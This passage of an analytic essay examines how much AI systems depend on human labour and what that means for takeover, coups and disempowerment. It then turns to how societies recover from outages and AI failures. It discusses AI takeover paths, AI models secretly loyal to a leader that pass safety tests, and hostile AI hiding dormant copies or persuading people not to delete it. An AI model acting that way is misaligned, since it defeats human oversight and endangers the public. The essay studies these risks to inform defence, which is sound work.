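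They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating such work is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. American engineers eventually made Fogbank again by trial and error, but they had a working society to support them. AI systems on their own would have to relearn chipmaking before their existing chips and power equipment wore out.

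Neither forecaster offers a model that would settle the question. Lee's experience with robots is a good guide if engineering continues at roughly its present speed, but not if AI makes it much faster. Both say they would change their minds if robots improved much faster or more slowly than they expect over the next few years.

### A small workforce directed by AI

AI systems may become hard to stop well before they are self-sufficient. Cotra describes an earlier milestone where about a thousand people still do physical work alongside millions of robots. The workers wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. They need no special training, so the AI can easily replace anyone who refuses.

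Lee agrees that an AI system could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, provided people put up with it. But he thinks it would need many more people, perhaps tens of millions. If a robot fails at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to deal with it. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables, and these workers cannot all live in one place.

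Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because 40 million people are only about 0.5% of the world's population. If AI needed 10,000 people, it would have to win over roughly one person in 800,000. It would now need particular people with rare skills, and others to feed and care for them, but once AI supplies the skills itself, it will be able to use almost anyone.

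As fewer people are needed to make and power AI, each remaining worker can do more damage by walking out. If 200 technicians kept the last chip factories running, they could stop production on their own. But 200 people are much easier to bribe, threaten or guard than 40 million. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole process of making and powering AI and track how many people it needs over time.

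In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages of automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce any output without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow production more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. She notes that no major industry has reached even adequacy, because without people output would fall to zero.

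Labour would lose its power gradually over these stages. When the industries that make and run AI reach adequacy, AI systems could survive human extinction, but their output might fall by 99%. People could no longer destroy AI by refusing to work, but they would still have a great deal of bargaining power. That power would shrink as AI approached parity and would be gone by supremacy.

### Why needing people is limited protection

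An AI system that needs human labour could pay people for it without having to obey them. A copper miner does not usually know who will use the copper, and a company that secretly took orders from an AI would look like any other customer to its suppliers. People can withhold their labour from a hostile AI only if they know they are working for one, so this protection depends on detection, which replacing workers with AI may already have weakened. Cotra also expects that an AI might manipulate or coerce some people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

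People have often worked for rulers who oppressed them. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and mostly kept control of them anyway. The blogger thezvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that dictators have to keep people alive and able to work and fight, and risk rebellion if they go too far. Being needed therefore gives people good protection against extinction but much less against losing their freedom. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while depending on people for important physical tasks.

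Loss of control and human extinction may be years apart. The AI researcher known as Davidad, whom thezvi quotes, thought the difficulty of robotics put extinction 10 to 20 years away, but that people could irrecoverably lose control within one to five. If he is right, people might still be maintaining power stations years after losing any real say in how the power is used.

A mass walkout would also hurt the people who took part. If AI ran the hospitals and the freight network, workers who cut off its electricity would cause the same damage as an official shutdown. People would still need food during the outage, whereas an AI system can restart from a stored copy months after losing power.

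Even so, an AI system that depends on people has less reason to attack suddenly. To survive without them, it would first have to acquire robots, factories and power stations, which takes time and is hard to hide. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency, since this could give early warning of an attempted takeover.

### How economies and states depend on people

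*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. According to the paper, people keep institutions working in their interests both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and just by being needed. Companies make things people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%.

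States need people as taxpayers, which gives governments a reason to educate them and keep them productive. States also need police and soldiers, who may refuse to attack their own communities or may stand aside while others overthrow the government. They need officials and judges too, who use their own judgement when they apply the law.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between states to remove these forms of dependence one by one. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.

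They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Wages may give little warning that workers are about to lose their bargaining power. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Workers would have the most bargaining power shortly before losing it, when few would see a reason to use it. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why high wages are weak evidence that workers will keep their power.

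The historical part of the argument needs qualifying, because rulers needed labour long before the Industrial Revolution and for centuries many of them got it from serfs. Needing people's work was evidently not enough to make rulers respect their wishes. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discusses in an interview with Wiblin the idea that democracy may be a brief episode that began around the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a reason for the change, which is that states came to need educated workers and motivated armies. If the type of work matters this much, people may lose influence while they still have jobs. Workers who follow instructions through an earpiece, for example, would be in a position more like that of serfs than of engineers.

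### What refusal has achieved

In March 1920, troops backing the politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin. The army's leaders refused to fight the rebels, which helped the coup succeed at first, and the elected government fled. Millions of workers then went on strike, shutting down trains, power and newspapers. Senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up after four days because workers and officials refused to cooperate.

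Refusal works badly when the people in charge can replace those who refuse. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept many flights running with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and the army went in under other commanders. AI could let the people in charge replace almost any worker without recruiting anyone.

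Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26% of the violent ones. Success was more likely when members of the security forces changed sides. This supports the idea that rulers depend on cooperation, although people may also be more willing to join peaceful campaigns that already look likely to win. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about a third in the 2010s, before AI could replace many workers. Chenoweth suggested the decline was partly because movements had come to rely on demonstrations and neglected strikes.

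People also find it hard to refuse together. If every worker in a factory is willing to strike, but only once half the others have walked out, all of them may stay at their machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make collective refusal harder, because a government could use it to predict unrest and stop it before it spread. AI could also help workers organise, but only if they can use it without the government watching.

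### Coups that need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People would hold power after such a coup, so it would not be an AI takeover, but both become possible because AI replaces people who might have refused to cooperate. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover if the plotters' AI systems were secretly pursuing their own goals and helped with the coup before taking power themselves.

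The report describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could build AI systems that pass safety tests but later obey someone to whom they are secretly loyal. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. All three require AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely.

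Replacing the staff of an AI company could eventually give its chief executive control of military weapons. Suppose he has dismissed most of the engineers and relies on AI systems that do whatever he says. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no employee is left to object or tell a journalist. If the armed forces use those models years later to design or control weapons, he may be able to command the weapons.

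If AI reduces the number of people a plot needs, the plot will usually be easier to keep secret, even if the army is nowhere near fully automated. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of officers to 10, the chance rises to about 60%. Real plotters pick officers who are likely to agree, and officers influence one another, so the true figures would be different.

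Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. The organisers of each coup found enough people willing to take part, so human soldiers have been an unreliable safeguard in many countries. Coups have been rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, so these countries would lose the most protection if AI replaced their soldiers.

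A successful coup might also be harder to reverse. Kapp could not govern without workers, civil servants and a bank, but a ruler with enough AI could. He could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him, who are often best placed to remove a dictator.

### Whether people can keep influence without working

Pensioners show that people can have influence without working. Most of them do no paid work, but in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Their influence comes from votes, property and legal rights. Perhaps everyone could keep influence in the same way if AI replaced human workers.

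The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi quotes, argues that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against one person. He expects rival AI systems to check one another too, and doubts that those in China and America would cooperate much against people. thezvi replies that people would lose control even without such cooperation if competition forced every company to put AI in charge to survive.

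thezvi is right that Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a conspiracy. But Cowen's point about individuals still has some force, because people without economic power often keep their rights for reasons that have nothing to do with their labour. What matters is who enforces those rights. Pensioners live in countries where working people run the courts and the police, and most of those people have parents and expect to grow old. A society in which nobody worked would have no such group to rely on.

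Voting has the same weakness. An election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and the police and army accept the result. As long as people do those jobs, voters can keep their influence even if most of them are unemployed. Humans also need to remain the majority of voters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, earn money and come to outnumber human voters. Legislatures can prevent this by denying robots the vote, although AI-run businesses could lobby them to grant it.

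Ownership might also help. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of company for AI agents, suggests directing some of the profits from automation to people who lose their jobs. A human owner also has a reason to stop an AI agent from spending the company's money on its own goals. But owners can lose control of what they legally own. Duvenaud gives the example of kings, who once had absolute power and owned everything but ended up as figureheads. The parallel is only partial, because the kings lost power to other people and many of their descendants still live very comfortably.

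Governments could instead tax AI and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, accepts this danger and argues for passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It compares such a future to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most of their citizens are well off by world standards but have little say in government, which makes the two countries better examples of relative disempowerment.

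Norway is also rich in oil and one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when companies found the oil, which supports the advice to build institutions before the money arrives. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work, so it does not show that democracy would survive if the state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country where few people worked but voters could still remove the government would not meet this standard. It would come much closer if AI also ran the police and the army, because voters would have no one to turn to if a government ignored an election.

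### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI systems, like soldiers and officials, could refuse orders. Companies already train AI models to decline some harmful requests, and Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups. Such AI could be a better safeguard than people, because nobody could pressure it by threatening its family or pension, and engineers could test its response to thousands of hypothetical orders before anyone gave a real one.

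It is hard to say what the AI should do, however. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give opposite instructions and both claim the law is on their side. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, or the rulings of a special committee, but either choice could give those people enough power to stage a coup themselves. Its most confident advice is to test the rules in advance against a very large number of difficult cases. Leaders may also not want AI that can refuse orders. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for checking that the orders are legal.

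Copies of an AI model are also likely to make the same decision, whereas soldiers can disagree with one another. If a model has a 10% chance of obeying a particular unlawful order, a thousand copies may still have about a 10% chance of all obeying it. If the operation instead needed three models from separate companies, each with an independent 10% chance of obeying, the chance of all three obeying would be 0.1%. This is a good reason to follow Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers, though models with similar training would share some mistakes, making the chance higher than 0.1%.

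Letting military AI systems judge for themselves which orders are lawful is also dangerous, because nobody may be able to command them if their judgement is wrong or their goals are hostile. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing the AI to decline an order but not to act against the person who gave it. Generals will probably resist even that, because a refusal at the wrong moment could lose a battle.

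### Where replacement matters most

Replacing a soldier and replacing an accountant have very different effects on people's power to refuse.

| Work that AI takes over | What people can currently do by refusing | Main danger if they can no longer do it |
|---|---|---|
| Office work in general | Disrupt companies and government services | Slow loss of income and political influence |
| Key staff at AI companies | Expose or block secret changes to models | Hidden loyalties in later AI systems |
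| Mining, power and chip production | Cut off AI's electricity and hardware | AI could survive human extinction |
| Policing | Decline to arrest opponents or break up protests | Governments could suppress resistance cheaply |
| Military | Decline to join a coup or fire on civilians | A small group, or an AI system, could rule by force |

The military matters most, because whoever controls it can decide whether votes, property and court rulings still count. Police come next, for much the same reason. A country that automated most of its offices but kept human soldiers and police would still have people who could refuse to enforce an illegal order, which would give it time to correct its mistakes. If it automated its army first, it could lose this safeguard while almost everyone still had a job. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to be one of the strongest pressures to automate.

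Office work makes up a much larger share of employment, and replacing it could slowly weaken most people's economic position. But few office workers could stop a takeover by refusing to work. The exceptions are people in sensitive jobs that employ few people, such as the engineers who train AI models and the officials who run elections. Keeping people in those jobs would cost little compared with preserving office work in general.

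Progress in robotics affects both protections that labour provides, though perhaps not at the same time. Lee's doubts about robot hands and repair are good reasons to expect that AI will need human miners and technicians for a long while, but they are less reassuring about soldiers. A drone does not need hands to fire a weapon, and an army can afford to replace machines that a mining company would consider too unreliable. Human soldiers could therefore lose their power to refuse many years before AI systems can do without human miners.

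## Recovering essential services without AI: evidence from past outages

After officials or workers stop a failing AI system, someone has to restore the services that relied on it. No country has had to do this on a large scale. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks, software faults and blackouts that suddenly forced organisations to work without systems they used every day.

### What recovery requires

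If a grid company has disconnected its switching software and half its districts have no power, it needs people who know which lines to reconnect and in what order, because reconnecting too many customers at once can cause a second blackout. They also need tools that work without the software, such as hand-operated switches, radios and paper maps.

To return to normal, the company also needs a copy of the software from before the fault or attack. Engineers can reinstall most ordinary programs from a backup. An AI model may be harder to restore, because if it learned a dangerous flaw in training, every copy has that flaw and earlier versions may too. The company would then have to manage without the model until its supplier trained one without the flaw.

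All of this has to happen before stocks run out. If a hospital has diesel for three days, its patients are probably safe if the company restores power in two, but some may die if it takes four, even if every step of the recovery eventually succeeds.

### Coupling and slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems leave people so little time. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step leads quickly to the next in a fixed order, and there is little *slack*, meaning spare time, supplies, equipment or staff. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, because workers cannot pause a reaction while they look for a missing part. A university is loosely coupled, because a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. Perrow added that a tightly coupled system usually has only the safety margins its designers planned, whereas people in a loosely coupled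 one can often improvise.

Charles Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly expects "normal AI accidents" because companies are adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to already complex systems. He expects most of these accidents to be much smaller than a national catastrophe, but the damage could add up.

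A small cut in staff can make recovery from an outage much slower, because it can remove most of the spare capacity used to clear the backlog. Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 claims a day and has enough staff to handle 1,250. If its computers fail for two days, 2,000 claims pile up. The staff can then clear 250 of these a day on top of the new claims, so they catch up in eight days. If the company had cut its staff by 16%, leaving enough to handle 1,050 claims a day, catching up would take 40 days.

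On an ordinary day both versions of the company finish all their work, so the extra staff look like waste. Jackson argues that companies and countries that handle AI accidents well could overtake those that adopted AI first, because success depends on the benefit of AI minus the harm from its accidents. That gives managers a reason to keep some extra staff. But the company pays for them every month, and much of the benefit goes to customers, so managers will probably keep fewer than society needs.

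AI can also provide spare capacity. If software handled the claims, it might clear all 2,000 within an hour of coming back online. That helps when the outage is short. But if the AI has failed and nobody can process claims without it, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day until the company repairs or replaces it.

### Five outages compared

| Outage | Cause | Scale | Time to recover | How people restored service |
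|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Hackers switched off substations remotely | About 225,000 customers | 3 to 6 hours for power; over two months for remote control | Crews drove to substations and switched them on by hand |
| Maersk, June 2017 | Destructive malware | About 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | About 10 days to rebuild its computer network | Staff handled cargo without their usual systems while others reinstalled them |
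| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Malware that demanded a ransom | About 22,000 computers in 40 countries | About a week to regain most production | Workers ran plants manually while engineers restored backups |
| CrowdStrike customers, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Six days for about 97% of computers | Technicians repaired many computers one at a time |
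| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rising voltage that disconnected power plants | More than 50 million people | About 12 hours for Portugal's main grid and 15 for Spain's | Operators restarted power plants and drew power from neighbouring countries |

The Ukrainian case is the closest to the grid example. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes operators watching their cursors move by themselves as hackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. To obstruct the repair, the hackers also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and destroyed the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations.

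Crews worked around most of this sabotage by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which did not require the destroyed devices. According to SANS, an organisation that trains cybersecurity staff, all customers had power again within three to six hours. The companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

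Manual work also kept Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, in business after the ransomware attack of March 2019. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its computers from backups. The BBC reported that retired workers returned to some plants to help run them manually. A week after the attack, the worst-hit division was producing 70 to 80% of its normal output. But its building systems unit was still almost at a standstill, so having workers on site was evidently not enough everywhere.

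Maersk, a Danish shipping company, had a harder time finding a clean copy to restore from. The NotPetya malware had spread from Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers across the company. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had rebuilt the network in ten days and that cargo volume had fallen by only 20% in the meantime. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

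Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on luck. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the malware had destroyed almost every copy of the records that controlled who could use which part of the company's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that office before the malware reached it. Without that copy, Maersk's skilled staff would have needed much longer to recover.

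CrowdStrike, a security company, already had a correct version of its software and withdrew the faulty update 78 minutes after automated distribution began, but computers that had installed the update crashed before they could download the correction. Repairs took days because someone often had to sit at each computer, start it in a special mode and delete a file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with all the changes. Other large American airlines recovered sooner.

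### People and automation in the Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is good evidence for the value of automation as well as of human workers. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, too quickly for anyone in a control room to work out a response. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises an inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to several interacting problems, including weak voltage control. As the voltage rose, power plants disconnected, which raised the voltage further.

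Operators may have made things slightly worse. About half an hour earlier, they had noticed unstable power flows and steadied them by connecting more lines and sending less power to France. This also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the reasons the later problems escalated. Better automatic voltage control might have prevented the blackout.

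The automatic defences that did exist cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of the European grid, which suffered no significant disturbance. They also disconnected customers to save the remaining supply, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, as ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains.

Restoring power took hours and left more room for human judgement. Most power plants need electricity to start, so Spain first drew power from France and Morocco. It then used plants capable of a *black start*, which means starting without outside power. Portugal began with two such plants and later got help from Spain. Each of these plants powers a small separate network, or island, and operators gradually join the islands together. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, although some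 of the first attempts had failed.

Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's main grid, reported reconnecting all its substations by 04:00 and restoring 99.95% of demand by 07:00. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, restoration ended at 14:36 that afternoon, about 26 hours after the blackout began. Red Eléctrica (2026) says its staff played a key role in the recovery. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in praising its staff, and nobody knows how quickly a fully automated restart would have gone.

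### Advantages that an AI catastrophe might remove

All five outages support some optimism. Most customers had their service back within about ten days, even when attackers had destroyed thousands of computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that many researchers regard the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible. Some caution is necessary because large companies that recover are more likely to publish their story than small ones that close. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) also points out that the Ukrainian outage was minor by national standards.

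Experienced staff were available in every case. In Ukraine they knew how to run substations by hand, and Norsk Hydro could call on people who had worked before its plants relied so heavily on computers. Like the COBOL programmers, retired workers will eventually be too old to help.

Help also came from places that the failure had not reached. France and Morocco helped Spain, and Maersk could buy thousands of new computers from suppliers that were still operating. SANS and E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American electricity companies, recommend that power companies arrange in advance to borrow staff and equipment from one another. Such arrangements do not help when the same failure hits the neighbours too.

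No attack was under way during most of these recoveries. The hackers in Ukraine did their damage in advance or within a few hours, and the CrowdStrike update and the Iberian blackout had no attacker. A hostile AI system might keep interfering with the recovery. Gruetzemacher warns that it could leave dormant copies of itself on many devices, or persuade people not to delete it. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account of the 2015 attack, advises companies to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation.

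Essential services can be restored even while an opponent keeps attacking them. Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations, and engineers have kept restoring supply, although often with long rolling blackouts. Ukraine had experienced crews and received transformers and other equipment from abroad. Society might survive an AI catastrophe in the same way if it still had skilled crews and outside help. The worst case would be losing both while still facing an opponent.

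### The Ukrainian attack after ten years of automation

Suppose one company owns all the substations that the hackers attacked in 2015 and has spent ten years automating them. An AI system runs the network, and no employee has switched a line by hand since it was installed. The company still employs crews to repair cables, but it has replaced its manual switches with ones that accept only electronic commands. Hackers then repeat the attack, opening the breakers at 50 substations and destroying the devices that carry commands to the breakers.

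| Recovery step | In 2015 | After ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Operators saw their cursors move | Monitoring software or customers report the blackout | Possibly slower |
| Cut off the hackers | Staff took the control systems offline | Technicians can still do this | Survives |
| Reach the substations | Crews drove there | Repair crews drive there | Survives |
| Choose a safe order for reconnecting districts | Staff knew the network | The company has to find former operators or borrow some | Slower |
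| Close the breakers | Crews did it by hand | There are no manual switches | Fails |
| Replace the destroyed devices | Still unfinished after two months | Technicians can do it if they have parts and clean software | Survives, but customers have to wait for it |

Because of the failed step, the automated company cannot restore power until it has replaced the destroyed devices. In 2015, crews restored power first and could leave the devices for later. If replacing them took two months again, the blackout would last two months instead of six hours.

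Two months is probably too pessimistic, because the Ukrainian companies had less reason to hurry once crews were running the substations by hand. A company whose customers had no electricity would have parts flown in. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to keep spare devices and to store clean copies of their software securely. With enough spares, and technicians who could fit and test ten devices a day, the company would reconnect its last substation after five days. Some customers would still be without power for five days in December, which is 20 times as long as six hours and two days longer than the hospital's diesel would last.

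Losing the manual switches delays recovery more here than losing the operators. If the company had kept the switches, a retired operator could tell repair crews over the radio which breakers to close, and power might return within a day or so. Without those switches, operators could do little until the new devices were installed. In other services, losing skilled people matters more. A hospital that lost its diagnostic AI would still have microscopes, but doctors need many years of training to recognise a rare cancer with one.

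Automation might also have prevented the attack. The hackers spent more than six months inside the companies' networks, and Idaho National Laboratory counted 34 signs of the attack that someone had a good chance of noticing before the blackout. An AI monitoring the networks constantly might have caught several. But SANS and E-ISAC suggest that automation had made the companies attractive targets, because hackers could open their breakers remotely.

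A company that has fewer outages can still be worse off if each one lasts much longer. If automation made a successful attack ten times less likely but the resulting blackout 20 times longer, customers would lose twice as many hours of power on average. The harm might more than double, because a five-day blackout is far more dangerous than 20 six-hour blackouts.

The outcome would be even worse if the AI system itself had opened the breakers because of a flaw in its training. New devices would only reconnect the substations to a system that the company could no longer trust. The company would have to find or write a simpler control program and test it, and few people who understood the network would be left to do this.

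### Whether AI differs from electricity

Irreversible dependence on a technology is not a sufficient reason to reject it. Rich societies already depend on electricity and computers and could not give them up without enormous harm, yet people in these societies live longer and more safely than their ancestors did. Electricity powers water treatment, refrigeration and hospitals, and saves far more lives than blackouts take. The Iberian blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, and it was over in about a day.

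The comparison also supports the earlier argument that a modest number of specialists can protect everyone else. Cities relied on engineers who could restart the power stations after a blackout, rather than continuing to employ lamplighters. A society that uses AI might likewise need only enough experts to repair and restart its AI systems.

Restoring the failed system works well for many malfunctions. If an update makes an AI system fail, engineers can go back to the previous version, as CrowdStrike's customers eventually did. Restoration works much less well when restarting the AI is dangerous. After a blackout, everyone wants the electricity back, and electricity doesn't have goals of its own, as an AI might. After an attempted takeover, or the discovery of a serious flaw in a widely used model, people might have to run hospitals and freight without that AI for months. They would need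 workers or simpler machines that could do its work.

AI could also take over the work of restoring AI, whereas electricity never replaced the engineers who restore it. Two systems could then each depend on the other to restart. If an AI system runs the grid from a data centre, and the data centre's backup power runs out, the AI cannot restart the grid until the grid supplies it with electricity. Facebook had a milder version of this problem in October 2021, when a fault took its services offline for about six hours and disabled many of the internal tools its engineers would normally have used to find it. Designers can avoid such circular dependencies, for instance by giving the grid a separate control system with its own power, but they have to look for them in advance.

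Electricity is safe partly because grid operators prepare for it to fail, with trained staff and black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid. Operators have had more than a century of practice, yet some of these plants did not start when Spain and Portugal needed them. According to Digital Substation, the final report of the inquiry into that outage calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years.

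## Using AI systems to respond to AI failures

In 2019 Carl Shulman predicted that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the damage that other AI systems had done. He offered no test of this, but as of late 2026 there is some relevant evidence, mostly from computer security and AI safety research.

Optimists accept that replacing workers removes people who could help in an emergency, but they expect AI to add more response capacity than it removes. AI can find software flaws before attackers do, help engineers decide what to repair first, and speed up research into safer AI. A grid company needs months or years to train an operator, but it could run a thousand copies of a capable AI responder on the night of a blackout.

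AI may also make society rich enough to pay for better protection. If it made a $30 trillion economy 1% larger, a tenth of the gain would be $30 billion a year, ten times what preparing for a shutdown was worth in the freight example. But the money helps only if someone spends it on spare parts and backup power before the emergency.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

The clearest evidence comes from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, completed in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, explains that teams built systems that used AI to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of those. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases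 AI’s power to secure America’s health care* puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew that the systems had missed 16. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists went on to find 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026.

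Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger but harder to assess. It began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

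Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Few of the possible flaws had been fixed, according to figures Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
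| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for everything at once. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

Outsiders are more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. Security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list, with 15 new ones in the two months to November. That count is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

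Many reports also turn out to be wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck. Stenberg had to spend time on every false report. This is only one project, and Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate covers only findings that security firms had checked.

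Glasswing is therefore good evidence that AI can help skilled people respond to failures, but weak evidence that it can replace them. AI made flaws so easy to find that there were too few people to check and repair them. Some of the delay comes from how volunteers work, since companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AI could also write more of the patches, as it did in DARPA's contest, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust a patch before millions of computers installed it.

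Attackers can use the same AI abilities as defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI would strengthen some arguments on each side. Defenders can watch their own networks and prepare them in advance, while attackers can choose when to strike and need to succeed only once. Anthropic acknowledges extra risk while AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

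### AI systems that do safety research

A software patch may not remove a flaw that comes from an AI model's training. Someone has to work out how to train the model differently. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can do this. Two of the three work with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 ran the automated researchers, so the company had an interest in the result.

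For each of ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then used the score to look for a better method.

The score on each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

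improvement = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80% would therefore get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such results (the *n*th root of *n* results multiplied together). This mean is zero if any result is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the score on one test and neglecting another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

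For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

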